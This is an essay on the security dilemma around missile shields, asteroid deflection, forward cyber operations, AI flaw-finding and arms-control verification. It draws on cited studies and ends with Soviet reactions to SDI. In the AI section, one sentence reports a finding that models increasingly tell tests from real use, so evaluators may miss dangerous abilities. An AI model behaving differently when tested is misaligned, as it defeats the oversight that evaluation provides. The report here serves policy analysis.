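### Why orbital interceptors have to cover the globe

An interceptor in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, so it can't stay near a launch site as a ship can. To keep one within reach of the site at all times, the owner needs enough interceptors that another arrives as each one leaves.

Stein, Lewis and Lair (2026), in *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome*, estimate how many interceptors this takes, using a model that the physicists Gregory Canavan and Edward Teller published in 1990. The interceptors would strike while the missile's engines were burning, because once they stop, the bright exhaust disappears and the missile can release its warheads and decoys. North Korea's Hwasong-15 burns for 289 seconds and Russia's Topol for about 186. Part of that time goes to detecting the launch, judging whether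 it is a threat and assigning an interceptor, which then has only the remaining seconds to reach the missile.

Suppose a missile burns for 100 seconds, the interceptor's owner takes 30 seconds to respond, and the interceptor flies at 4 kilometers per second. In the remaining 70 seconds, the interceptor can reach a missile up to 280 kilometers away, so it covers about 246,000 square kilometers. To protect against launches from anywhere in North Korea, whose northern edge is at 42.9 degrees north, the interceptors have to be spread over the whole band between 42.9 degrees north and south, which is 68 percent of the Earth's surface, or about 347 million square kilometers. So the owner needs about 1,400 interceptors in orbit for each one within reach of the launch site, and about 5,600 to stop four missiles fired together.

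Stein and colleagues estimate that defending against a handful of North Korean missiles would take over 5,000 interceptors if the missiles burned for 100 seconds. They included that case to show how much depends on burn time, and North Korea may not be able to build such a missile yet. For a missile that burns for 190 seconds, the same calculation gives about 1,100 interceptors against four missiles. Other estimates also vary widely. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* cites a Congressional Budget Office estimate of 1,000 to 2,000 interceptors against one or two liquid-fueled North Korean missiles, and an American Physical Society estimate of 40,000 against ten solid-fueled ones, which burn faster.

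In the example, only about four of the 5,600 interceptors are near North Korea at any moment. The rest are over other countries and oceans, with about four in reach of every other place in the band. The band includes China's three large new fields of missile silos, the most northerly of which is at 42.45 degrees, but not the Russian silos at Uzhur, at 55.4 degrees. A constellation built against North Korea alone would also cover China's silos, although four interceptors would do little against a field of 110 missiles launched together. The United States could move a ship away from China to reassure it, but could not stop the satellites from passing over China. If it later doubled the constellation because North Korea had built more missiles, it would also double the number of interceptors over China.

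Such interceptors could also be used against space rockets and satellites. Russia's Dnepr space rocket uses the first two stages of the SS-18 missile and launches from the same silos, so an interceptor that can stop one could stop the other. The owner of a large constellation could try to stop other countries from launching any satellites. It might also attack satellites already in orbit, though interceptors that find their targets by their bright exhaust might need a different sensor. According to Gallagher and Sankaran, Soviet military experts in the 1980s expected technology from the American Strategic Defense Initiative to be more practical for attacking satellites than for stopping missiles.

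An owner that responds in 15 seconds instead of 45 needs only about half as many interceptors, which saves a great deal of money. But Stein and colleagues warn that a 15-second response would leave practically no time to decide, and that the system might fire at peaceful space launches or research rockets. A 2003 American Physical Society study allowed 45 to 65 seconds to detect a launch through cloud and work out the missile's direction. The Arms Control Association's *Dome of Delusion* quotes President Trump's goal of destroying any missile launched at the United States "anytime, anywhere, and any place". A system that responded in 15 seconds would probably fire before anyone knew whether the missile was heading for the United States.

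People would still choose the targets, but months or years earlier, when they wrote the rules the system follows. Another country could see the satellites with a telescope, but it could not see the rules or tell when the owner had changed them.

### Turning asteroids away or toward Earth

Anyone able to push a dangerous asteroid away from Earth could also push a harmless one toward it. In *The Deflection Dilemma* (1994), the astronomers Carl Sagan, Steven Ostro and Alan Harris and the physicist Gregory Canavan, who had modeled orbital interceptors with Teller, examined how people might misuse this ability. Asteroid defense ought otherwise to be easier to accept, since it protects everyone and has no human enemy.

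A small push is enough to deflect an asteroid if it comes years before impact. Moving an asteroid by the radius of the Earth, about 6,400 kilometers, over ten years takes a change in speed of roughly 2 centimeters per second, ignoring the way orbits can magnify small changes. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so steering an asteroid into Earth that would otherwise miss by that distance takes a push about 60 times as strong. An attack is therefore harder than a defense, but an attacker has far more asteroids to choose from. A circle with 60 times the Earth's radius has 3,600 times the area, so roughly 3,600 asteroids pass within the Moon's distance for each one that hits, ignoring the pull of Earth's gravity. A defender might wait thousands of years for a large asteroid that needed deflecting, while an attacker with a powerful enough system could find one to misuse much sooner.

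Sagan and Ostro concluded that building a system to deflect asteroids too early might create a greater danger than the asteroids themselves. They wanted astronomers to find and track the dangerous asteroids first, since there would probably be many years to respond.

Critics replied that an asteroid makes a very bad weapon. It takes years to arrive and other countries could watch it coming, whereas a nuclear missile takes about half an hour. A state rich enough to redirect an asteroid could buy nuclear weapons for less, and probably has some already. Aiming is also difficult. The Earth travels its own diameter in about seven minutes, so an attacker targeting a particular country would have to control the arrival time to within minutes after years of flight.

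These replies are convincing about a government that wants something from its rivals, because it could not use an asteroid to win a war or make a quick threat, but less convincing about a group that wants to kill as many people as possible indiscriminately. The argument from cost also depends on deflection staying expensive. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that posed no danger, and shortened its orbit around a larger asteroid by about half an hour. This was far from a weapon, but it showed that a fairly small mission can measurably change an asteroid's motion.

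Even someone deflecting an asteroid in good faith would have to choose which countries to put at risk. The former astronaut Rusty Schweickart has pointed out that deflecting an asteroid moves its expected point of impact gradually across the Earth's surface until the asteroid misses. If the mission fails halfway, the asteroid may hit a country that was not originally in danger. The countries put at risk may reasonably want a say in the decision. They would at least have time to demand one, because the mission would take years and astronomers everywhere could check its progress.

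### Watching attackers inside their own networks

Cyber intrusions can be fast and are usually secret. A government that waits for hostile software to reach its own computers may have little time to respond, so it has a reason to look for attackers earlier. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists this among the special roles of national governments, which can break into rivals' networks to learn their capabilities and intentions, and to disrupt attacks before or while they happen.

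In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017), the political scientist Ben Buchanan argued that states create a new form of the security dilemma when they break into other states' networks to defend their own. A state that wants to be able to attack a network usually has to enter it well in advance, learn how it works and keep a hidden way back in. A state that only wants warning of attacks does much the same. A victim who discovers the intruder often cannot tell why it broke in. Even if the intruder has only been watching, it could use the same access to cause damage later. A cautious victim therefore assumes the worst and may break into the intruder's networks to find out what it is planning, which alarms the intruder in turn.

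Suppose country A finds country B's software on the computers of A's military hacking unit. B plausibly wanted to know what A was planning. That explanation is much weaker if A finds the software on the controls of a power station, because power stations don't launch cyberattacks. An intrusion's location is therefore some evidence of its purpose, much as heavy guns near a border were some evidence of an army's plans. This evidence is not conclusive, because a spy may pass through one network to reach another, and B could also use its access to the hacking unit's computers to disable them at the start of a war.

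Late in life, Jervis returned to these problems and, with Jason Healey and Divyam Nandrajog, collected 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, which Lohn uses to consider the effects of AI. One is that attack is a "lesser included case of espionage", meaning roughly that whoever can get in to spy can usually also get in to attack. Others are that offense and defense resemble and inform each other, that it is hard to signal one's intentions, and that states gain an advantage by using cyber capabilities rather than by possessing them. If the last proposition is right, a state has to be active in other states' networks to benefit at all, so a peaceful state can't reassure others as easily as it could by keeping a fleet in port.

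The United States adopted a policy of this kind in 2018, when the Defense Department announced that it would "defend forward" by disrupting hostile cyber activity at its source, including activity that fell short of armed conflict. Supporters argue that attackers are always at work, so a defender who waits lets them choose when and where to attack. The objection follows from Buchanan's argument. If Russian or Chinese officials find American software in their networks, they can't verify that it is there only to stop attacks, and they can use the same policy to justify entering American networks.

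American teams also search partner countries' networks for intruders, at the partners' invitation, in what the military calls "hunt forward" operations. The team may have the same skills and tools as one that breaks into a rival's network, and it works just as far from home, but the host knows the team is there and can decide where it may look. This consent makes the host less fearful, though a third country may still object if the team learns how to defeat that country's hackers.

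So far this dilemma seems to have caused much mutual intrusion but little war. Lohn notes that many scholars consider the effects of cyberattacks small and reversible, and that Healey and Jervis described cyber operations as a possible "pressure release valve". Rivals can hurt each other online without killing anyone. The danger would be greater in a crisis, when a government that discovered an intruder in its missile warning or command systems would have little time to find out why it was there.

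### AI that finds flaws to patch or exploit

Repairing a program and breaking into it both begin with finding its flaws, which AI models now do very well. A company or a criminal can use this ability to be the first to find weaknesses in the company's network.

Whoever finds a flaw in a program knows a possible way into every computer that runs it, until the people who maintain the program repair the flaw. A government that used AI to look for flaws could report some and keep others for its own use, and outsiders would see only the ones it reported.

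The *International AI Safety Report* (2026), by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, says that criminals and groups associated with states already use AI to assist in cyber operations, according to security analyses by AI companies. It also finds that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities. This would make it much harder to show a rival that a model was suitable only for defense.

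Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI is generally neutral between offense and defense, and that its use depends on how people develop, deploy and control it. But they expect attackers to have some natural advantages, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting a whole system. Lohn considers nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, and finds no single answer to whether AI will favor one side. Attackers have to succeed only once and can choose when to strike, but defenders design the network and can watch everything in it. A known flaw stays dangerous until someone repairs it, so much will probably depend on how quickly defenders can fix the flaws AI finds.

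Even if AI favored defenders, outsiders could not tell from the model itself how its owner would use it. Safeguards can stop ordinary users from misusing a model, but they offer little reassurance about the developer, who can remove them, or about a government that obtains the model without them.

### What inspectors would have to see

Inspection is one answer to this uncertainty, but governments have accepted it for some technologies and refused it for others. Vaynman and Volpe try to explain the difference in *Dual Use Deception* (2023). Almost every military technology is dual-use, meaning that it also has civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe argue that arms control depends on how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on the technology's integration, meaning how widely armed forces and the economy use it.

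The uses are easier to tell apart if they look different, come from different factories or are deployed differently, and if converting one into the other takes a long time. Where they are hard to tell apart, states need closer inspection to detect cheating. But the more widely a country uses a technology, the more an inspector can learn about things the treaty doesn't cover. An inspector checking a drone factory for armed drones, for instance, might learn the weaknesses of unarmed military drones or copy a commercial design.

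| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian versions easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since 1970: treaties with various kinds of checks | Warships, aircraft and tanks: treaties with limited inspections or none |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear technology: a treaty with intrusive inspections | Cyber weapons, recent drones, space technology since 1970: no agreements |

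Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right combination a "dead zone", because states need intrusive inspections there but can't afford to allow them.

A technology can become easier to control over time, as long-range rockets did. When the United States proposed a missile freeze in 1964, the Soviet Union was using the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and spacecraft. The Americans therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s, missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

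The purpose of a satellite became harder to identify. In the 1960s American intelligence could usually tell what a Soviet satellite was for. By the late 1970s both countries had spacecraft that could approach others in orbit, and a spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. During talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, the Soviets repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the Shuttle was civilian but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that the inspections needed to try might reveal too much about American satellites.

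Relations between the superpowers were also getting worse, and that alone might explain the failure. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the same governments signed SALT II, a treaty on missiles, in June 1979, while the satellite talks were stalled. This is good evidence that the technology mattered, but it wasn't the only obstacle. According to Gallagher and Sankaran, some American officials wanted anti-satellite weapons of their own and made sure that the negotiating position would not rule them out. The difficulty of verifying a ban may have been real, but it may also have suited these officials.

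Vaynman and Volpe tested their theory on 24 technologies, which they divided into 29 cases because some changed over time. Most cases fit the theory, but some are weak tests of it. They count motor vehicles as strong support because no treaty limits them, although few governments would probably want one. Biological weapons are the only technology in the dead zone with a treaty, and that treaty has no verification system.

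The distinction between military and civilian uses differs from Jervis's distinction between offense and defense. Even if a country openly admits that its orbital interceptors are military, its rivals will still want to know whether they can hit satellites. But disclosure is a problem here too. To prove that an interceptor cannot hit satellites, the owner might have to show inspectors its sensors and software, and a rival could use that knowledge to build missiles that the interceptor would miss.

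Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall into the dead zone, because military and civilian systems will look alike and both will be everywhere. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, applies their theory in more detail to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind current AI systems. He looks at four stages:

- **Inputs:** Data and algorithms reveal little about purpose. Computing power is easier to track, but the same chips can serve a climate model or a military simulation.
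- **Capabilities:** The more general a model is, the harder it is to call it civilian. One that helps with medical diagnosis could also help to sort battlefield casualties.
- **Use in a system:** Military hardware is usually easy to recognize. Software is less so, because developers can adapt a customer-service chatbot for intelligence work.
- **Deployment:** Separate civilian and military versions make the purpose clearer, while civilian advances that spread into military systems obscure it.

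Retraining a model for a new task takes far less work than building one, so conversion can be fast as well as hard to see. Hickey thinks this could make narrow defenses less reassuring. Software designed to predict the paths of medium-range missiles might be useless for anything else, while a more general model might handle long-range missiles too. The interceptor's speed and sensors would still limit what it could hit, and outsiders can estimate some of those limits. They would have much more trouble finding out what the software could do within those limits.

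For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states try to limit behavior instead of capabilities. A government can't easily prove that it has no way to destroy satellites, but others will notice if it destroys one. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that other states can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable when the damage is one lost satellite or one disrupted network, but it would be much harder to accept for a system that could disable a rival's means of retaliation the first time its owner broke the rules.

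## How rivals judge the intentions behind a defense

A state that can't safely wait to see how a rival will use a defense has to judge the rival's motives in advance. Because it can't observe motives directly, it has to infer them from the rival's choices. A choice is evidence about motives if greedy states and status-quo states would make it at different rates.

### What a choice reveals

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is greedy. It also thinks that 90 percent of greedy states and 60 percent of status-quo states would build a missile shield. Then the rival builds one. Of 100 states in the rival's position, 30 would be greedy, and 27 of those would build a shield. So would 42 of the 70 status-quo states. That makes 27 of the 69 builders greedy, so the government should raise its estimate to about 39 percent.

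Suppose that 5 percent of greedy states and 50 percent of status-quo states would agree to put a shield under the joint control of several countries. Out of 100 states, 30 of them greedy and 70 status-quo, 1.5 greedy states and 35 status-quo states would agree. If a rival agrees, the estimated chance that it is greedy should therefore fall from 30 percent to about 4 percent.

| What the rival does | Greedy states that would do it | Status-quo states that would do it | Chance that the rival is greedy (30% before) |
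|---|---|---|---|
| Builds a shield | 90% | 60% | 39% |
| Decides not to build one | 10% | 40% | 10% |
| Accepts joint control | 5% | 50% | 4% |
| Refuses joint control | 95% | 50% | 45% |

Building a shield is weak evidence of a state's intentions because most greedy states and most status-quo states would build one. Accepting joint control of the shield strongly suggests that a state is not greedy, since a greedy state that accepted would give up much of what it wanted the shield for. Refusing joint control is slightly stronger evidence of greed than building the shield, although half of all status-quo states would refuse too.

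The result also depends on what the government believed beforehand. If it had thought there was an 80 percent chance that its rival was greedy, the shield would raise that estimate to 86 percent, and joint control would lower it only to 29 percent. Two governments that interpret a concession the same way can therefore disagree about whether to trust the state that made it, because they started with different estimates.

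The example assumes that the government correctly observes its rival's actions. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a paper on formal models of conflict, distinguishes uncertainty about an adversary's preferences from imperfect observation of its actions, and either can lead to conflict. Suppose that 40 percent of greedy states would pretend to accept joint control while keeping a hidden way to override their partners. If outsiders can't tell pretended acceptance from genuine acceptance, then acceptance lowers the estimated probability that the rival is greedy only from 30 percent to about 26 percent.

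### How peaceful states can rationally alarm each other

Jervis attributed spirals partly to leaders' mistaken assumption that their rival knows they are peaceful. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), Charles Glaser asked whether states that didn't make this mistake could still spiral, and wrote that Jervis had not really explained this. Jervis had said that states often can't infer motives from weapons and therefore tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected that if weapons reveal nothing about motives, seeing them shouldn't change a government's opinion of its rival.

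In an article the same year, the political scientist Andrew Kydd added that a government may not know whether its rival is afraid of it. In the example, suppose that 90 percent of the status-quo states that fear the government would build a shield, but only 30 percent of those that do not. If the government thinks that half of them fear it, the overall rate is the 60 percent used above, and a shield raises its estimate of the chance that the rival is greedy to 39 percent. If it realized that all of them feared it, the rate would be 90 percent, the same as for greedy states, and a shield would not change its estimate. If it thought that none of them could fear a country as peaceful as its own, the rate would be 30 percent, and a shield would raise its estimate to 56 percent.

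Acheson and Connally reasoned in this last way about NATO in 1949. But as Glaser noted, a spiral does not require such an extreme belief, only that a government think its rival might be unafraid.

Glaser also asked why frightening a rival would leave a state worse off than before it armed. Jervis had explained only why the rival's response cancels some of the state's gain. Part of Glaser's explanation is that an insecure rival has more reason to expand, so it becomes harder to deter. A rival can become more insecure just by thinking worse of the state's motives, so even a defense that didn't work could have this effect if the rival saw the state try to build it.

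A state can be both greedy and insecure. In a 1992 article, Glaser argued that Jervis's models had overlooked such states. The standard advice for dealing with a greedy state is to deter it with more strength and resolve, but in *Fear Factor* (2024), which discusses China and Russia, Glaser wrote that the solution is "not so simple" for an insecure state. It is hard to choose a policy toward a state that is both, because a new defense might discourage its greed but also increase its fear.

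### Gestures that a greedy state would not make

A greedy state can promise peace as easily as any other, so a gesture is reassuring only if a greedy state would lose more by making it than a status-quo state would. Kydd modeled this as a two-round game in which two states each choose whether to cooperate without knowing whether the other is greedy. In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) use the following payoffs, where higher numbers are better.

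| | Both cooperate | It cooperates, the other defects | It defects, the other cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status-quo state | 2 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Greedy state | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 |

Status-quo and greedy states lose equally when the other side exploits them, but a greedy state gains more from exploiting others. Suppose each state thinks the other has a one-third chance of being a status-quo state. In a single round, a status-quo state would expect a payoff of 0 from cooperating and 1/3 from defecting, so it would defect, and two status-quo states would end up as rivals.

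Adding an earlier round with equal stakes changes this. A status-quo state that cooperates first expects 0 in that round and 2/3 in the next, because it will then know whether the other side can be trusted. If it defects first, it expects 1/3 in total, because the other side will no longer cooperate with it. A greedy state that cooperates first to gain the other's trust and then exploits it expects to lose 1/3 and then gain 2/3, for a total of 1/3. It does better to defect at once, which is worth 2/3. The two kinds of state therefore act differently in the first round, and each side learns which kind the other is.

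With these payoffs, this works only if the stakes of the first round are between two-thirds and twice those of the second. If they are half as large, a greedy state gains by pretending to be a status-quo state, and if they are three times as large, a status-quo state won't take the risk.

Kydd showed that peaceful states can reassure each other by starting with a concession of the right size, "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with". More distrustful states have to start with something smaller, and the range of sizes that work is narrower. If each state sees only a one-in-ten chance that the other is peaceful, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 percent of the second. Two governments are unlikely to value a concession that exactly, let alone agree on its value.

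### Reassurance that leaves a state exposed

Offensive realists think that a concession meant to show peaceful motives is nearly always either so minor that a greedy state would make it too or so dangerous that a peaceful state would not risk it. They call this the "Goldilocks problem". Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, concludes that a state can reveal its motives without endangering itself only when offense and defense are distinguishable and neither has the advantage.

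Montgomery is much less hopeful than Jervis, who called a world with distinguishable forces and a defensive advantage "doubly stable". Montgomery objects that greedy states also buy defensive forces when defense has the advantage. If 90 percent of both peaceful and greedy states would build a shield, building one gives rivals no evidence of a state's motives. A state that wants to prove itself peaceful then has to make a much larger concession. If offense has the advantage, even a small concession may be convincing, but it may also invite an attack.

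The world Jervis describes could still be stable, because states that are safe behind their defenses have less need to know what others want. But this does not help a rival that relies on retaliation. If shields became cheap, building one would reveal less about a state's motives, but the shield would be just as dangerous to that rival.

Montgomery illustrates his argument with the naval race between Britain and Germany, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies. When Khrushchev announced large troop cuts in January 1960, he said that nuclear missiles would more than make up for them, so Western governments could see the cuts as a way to save money. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced cuts that included withdrawing six tank divisions from Eastern Europe, along with units trained to cross rivers under fire. A surprise attack on Western Europe would have needed these forces, and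 withdrawing them also weakened the Soviet hold on its allies. Gorbachev's concession was much more convincing than Khrushchev's but also much riskier for the Soviet Union, and within a year most of those allied governments had fallen.

### Whether to assume the worst

Offensive realists such as John Mearsheimer argue that a government can't know another's intentions, and that those intentions may change, so a prudent government should prepare for the worst. Glaser replies that assuming the worst can lead to overly provocative policies. With the payoffs above, a state that sees a 70 percent chance of facing another status-quo state expects 1.1 from cooperating in a single round and 0.7 from defecting. If it instead treats the other state as certainly greedy, it will defect and give up 0.4 in expected payoff.

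But the answer changes, as in the Stag Hunt, if the worst outcome is bad enough. If exploitation means conquest, with a payoff of −10 instead of −1, the same state expects −1.6 from cooperating and should defect. It can decide this without assuming its rival is greedy, and new evidence can still change the decision. If joint control lowers the chance that the rival is greedy to 4 percent, cooperating is worth about 1.5 and defecting about 1, so the state should cooperate even though exploitation would still mean conquest.

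The objection that intentions change is harder to answer. Glaser accepts that nobody can eliminate uncertainty about future intentions, because leaders can't bind themselves or their successors to their present goals. In *Racing toward Tragedy?*, Liff and Ikenberry (2014) likewise call China's future intentions "unknowable—even to the most prescient of Chinese leaders". If a status-quo state has a 2 percent chance each year of becoming permanently greedy, a rival that puts the chance of greed at 4 percent today should put it at about 22 percent in ten years and 36 percent in twenty. If the rival risks being conquered, it should stop cooperating well before the tenth year. A shield may last for decades, so its owner's present motives matter less than how hard it would be for a later government to undo any limits on its use.

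Shiping Tang argued in 2008 that there are only two basic positions on this fear. Offensive realists hold that states should assume the worst about each other's intentions, which in effect removes the uncertainty. Nearly everyone else holds that states should not always assume the worst, and that they can and should try to reduce the uncertainty. Tang thought that neither position follows from anarchy or the other assumptions the theories share, so each is a separate assumption. Yoder and Haynes call the first position incoherent as a theory of rational states, because a rational government can't ignore informative signals. They allow that it might still describe how people behave, and they tested this.

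### A trust game in the laboratory

In Yoder and Haynes's experiment, 321 people, almost all undergraduates at Purdue University, played Kydd's game for money. A computer paired the players at random and told each one whether to play as a benign or a hostile type, with payoffs like those of a status-quo or a greedy state. Each player also learned the chance (one-third, one-half or two-thirds) that the other was benign. The stakes of the first round ranged from one-fifth to twice those of the second. Between rounds, the players guessed each other's type and said how sure they were. The experiment produced 8,046 observations.

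The players responded to costly signals as the model predicted, but much more weakly. Benign players sent fewer than 60 percent of the cooperative signals when the first-round stakes were lowest and nearly 85 percent when they were highest. Players who saw a cooperative signal also trusted it more when the stakes were highest. Pairs of benign players cooperated most often in the second round when the first-round stakes were intermediate, but even then they did so only a little over 40 percent of the time. In most of the conditions tested, the model predicted that they always would.

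Initial trust mattered more than Kydd had suggested. When players began with a two-thirds chance of facing a benign partner, benign pairs cooperated at most 54 percent of the time. They cooperated only 20 to 40 percent of the time when that initial chance was one-third, even at intermediate stakes.

Many players were too suspicious for their own good. Benign players defected in the first round 43 percent of the time when cooperating would have been the better choice. In one condition with high trust, cooperating first earned an average of $0.91 and defecting first earned $0.65. Those who made this mistake guessed their partner's type correctly 65 percent of the time, compared with 79 percent for those who cooperated, and a cooperative signal raised their trust by less. Since all the players faced the same rules, Yoder and Haynes conclude that worst-case thinking is a trait of some people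 rather than an inevitable result of anarchy.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) reports three other experiments, on signals of resolve, which are meant to show that a state will fight. Determined players were more likely to pay for a signal, but the players who received these signals did not back down as the senders expected. Resolve is different from peacefulness, but a government that makes a major concession to show peaceful intent could also find that its rival does not respond as it expected.

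### How Americans and Chinese judge each other

A popular remedy for this suspicion is perspective-taking, or deliberately considering how things look to the other side. According to *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes*, in The Journal of Politics, a growing number of scholars and commentators believe it would promote peace, and the idea has influenced the foreign policy of recent Democratic administrations in the United States. If each public understood that the other was afraid, it should be less likely to attribute the other's weapons to greed, as in the example where every status-quo state was known to be frightened.

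Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024), in *Perspective Taking and Security Dilemma Thinking*, ran parallel survey experiments in China and the United States and found signs of security dilemma thinking in both publics. They also found that perspective-taking was a less reliable remedy than scholars had assumed, and that it could backfire when people felt that the other side threatened their country's identity or goals. This may be because people who imagine the rival's point of view find hostility there as well as fear. Abbe (2026), in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph on how Americans and Chinese perceive each other, also warns that perspective-taking can make conflict worse.

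The evidence is mixed. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025) reanalyzes survey and experimental data from the two countries and finds that perspective-taking made people less willing to escalate, but little of this effect came from a change in how they viewed the security dilemma. Nationalism predicted support for hawkish policies more consistently.

In the most direct test of Jervis's idea, *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, Bell and Quek (2025) ran parallel experiments in the United States and China in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They prompted people to consider four things that ought to reduce their fear: that offensive and defensive forces can be told apart, that the two economies depend on each other, that both countries have nuclear weapons, and that each side's fear feeds the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. This suggests that explaining why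 a weapon is defensive will not reassure many people. But a survey prompt is much weaker than a real change in a rival's forces, so the result provides little evidence about how people would react if a rival gave up its tanks or let inspectors into its command center.

### From publics to leaders

Leaders, not ordinary people, decide how to respond to a foreign defensive system. They may judge a rival's intentions better than students or survey respondents do, because they have secret intelligence, expert advisers and private conversations with their counterparts. But the difference may be smaller than it seems. In *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), Joshua Kertzer compared 162 pairs of experimental treatments given to both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions.

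In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018) ran a survey experiment on members of Israel's parliament, the Knesset. Costly signals influenced how both the politicians and the public judged a country's resolve. But how credible a politician found a signal depended on their general views about foreign policy, not on their political or military experience. So a concession that satisfies one government might not satisfy the next, even if its leaders are equally experienced.

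Advisers do not necessarily correct these tendencies. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Wayne, Mukaigawara and colleagues, 2025) reports a large experiment in which groups began with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less when new information arrived. If the same is true of judgments about greed, a cabinet that starts out suspicious would need an even larger concession than the updating model implies.

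Powerful countries may be especially prone to fear. In experiments reported in *The Damocles Delusion*, Chinese and American respondents who imagined leading a powerful country felt more threatened by a neighbor acquiring nuclear weapons than those who imagined leading a weaker one. A 2020 survey of Russian elites showed the same pattern. Feeling powerful seems to make people rely more on intuition, so a strong state may be harder to reassure than its safety would suggest.

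These studies give more reason to think that leaders react to a signal as the public does than that they want the same things. According to analysts quoted in The Star's *What do ordinary Chinese think of US rivalry* (2025), the Chinese government was often less keen than many of its citizens to push the United States out of East Asia. A survey of the Chinese public might therefore show how a new American concession would shift opinion, but overstate how hostile the government already was.

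### The radar in South Korea

In July 2016, after a North Korean nuclear test and satellite launch that year, the United States and South Korea announced that they would deploy THAAD, an American missile defense system. Its interceptors can hit short- and medium-range missiles near the end of their flight, up to about 200 kilometers away. A Chinese missile headed for the United States would pass far out of their reach, but China still objected strongly, mainly because of the system's radar.

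The radar has two modes. One guides the system's own interceptors, and the other searches much farther away for missiles that have just been launched. Estimates vary, but analysts commonly put its range at about 600 kilometers in the first mode and 2,000 or more in the second, enough to see deep into China. The Chinese arms control scholar Li Bin argued that it could watch Chinese warheads from behind as they separated from their decoys, which radars in Alaska could not do. American interceptors elsewhere could then use this information to pick out the real warheads, which might weaken China's ability to retaliate.

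In response to Chinese objections, American and South Korean officials said that the THAAD missile defense system in South Korea was aimed only at North Korea and that its radar would operate in its shorter-range mode. The United States already had two radars of the same type in Japan, so a third would add less than China feared. But both modes use the same equipment, and a crew can reportedly switch between them within hours. China could not easily check which mode was in use and had no way to be sure that a later American government would keep to the shorter-range one.

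Chinese critics also pointed out that the battery's site, in the southeast of the country, was too far away to protect Seoul. This looked suspicious, but the site made sense for defense because the battery covered ports and bases through which American reinforcements would arrive in a war, and shorter-range Patriot interceptors could defend the capital. Either a greedy or a status-quo United States would have had good reason to deploy the system against North Korea, so under the updating model the deployment should barely have changed China's view of American intentions. China could still object to the radar's capabilities, whatever it thought of those intentions.

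China put economic pressure on South Korea by restricting group tours there, and the number of Chinese visitors fell by about half in 2017. It also closed many of the stores in China owned by Lotte, the South Korean company that had provided the land for the THAAD battery. In October 2017 South Korea's foreign minister said the government was not considering more THAAD batteries, would not join an American missile defense network, and would not turn its cooperation with the United States and Japan into a military alliance. The next day the two countries agreed to repair their relations, though the radar stayed in place.

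## How rivals have responded to missile shields, from the 1980s to Golden Dome

China answered the radar in South Korea mainly with economic pressure. The Soviet Union, Russia and China have responded to larger American shields in a more expensive way, by working on weapons to defeat them. Such weapons are better evidence of real alarm than complaints are, because they cost money. But a government may want a weapon for other reasons and blame the shield afterwards. It helps to check when work on the weapon began and to ask, as Jervis did about tanks, whether the government would still want it if the other side had no shield.

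### Soviet objections to SDI

Four days after Reagan's speech in March 1983, *Pravda* published an interview with the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov. He granted that laymen might find the plan attractive because Reagan talked about defense. But he said the United States was also improving its offensive missiles, and with both missiles and a shield it could strike first and then stop whatever the Soviet Union fired back. Andropov called this "a bid to disarm the Soviet Union". In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev said the Americans "advertise a space shield but are forging a space sword".

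Much of the Soviet criticism of SDI was propaganda, but FitzGerald (1987), in *Soviet Views on SDI*, argued that Soviet leaders also believed it. She relied on official publications meant for Soviet readers, reasoning that a government can hardly mislead its own officers just to fool foreigners. Since 1977, the Soviet writers she studied had used "military superiority" to mean the ability to strike first and escape devastating retaliation, and this is what they accused the United States of seeking through SDI. They said almost nothing about the Soviet Union's own work on missile defense.

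American analysts reasoned in much the same way about Soviet defenses. Podvig's *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?* quotes an American intelligence estimate from the time of Reagan's speech. According to the estimate, Soviet leaders would have little confidence in their missile defenses against a full American attack but would see considerable value in them against a weakened retaliation.

Soviet commentators said both that SDI could not work and that it made war more likely. Both could be true if the shield would fail against a full attack but stop one weakened by a US first strike. However, Andrei Kokoshin, then a scholar at Moscow's Institute of the USA and Canada, wrote that the shield would be of virtually no benefit even to a country that struck first. If he was right, the shield could make war more likely only if Americans overestimated it. A Soviet colonel, L. Semeyko, warned of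 this in 1984, saying that an "illusory hope" of complete protection might tempt the United States to start a war.

### What the Soviet Union built

The papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Communist Party's secretary for the defense industry, were studied by Podvig and suggest that SDI had little effect on Soviet weapons programs at first. The commission that oversaw military industry scheduled about 20 meetings for the third quarter of 1983, and none concerned Reagan's plan. A group of experts under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov concluded that even prototypes of laser and similar weapons were unlikely before about 2000.

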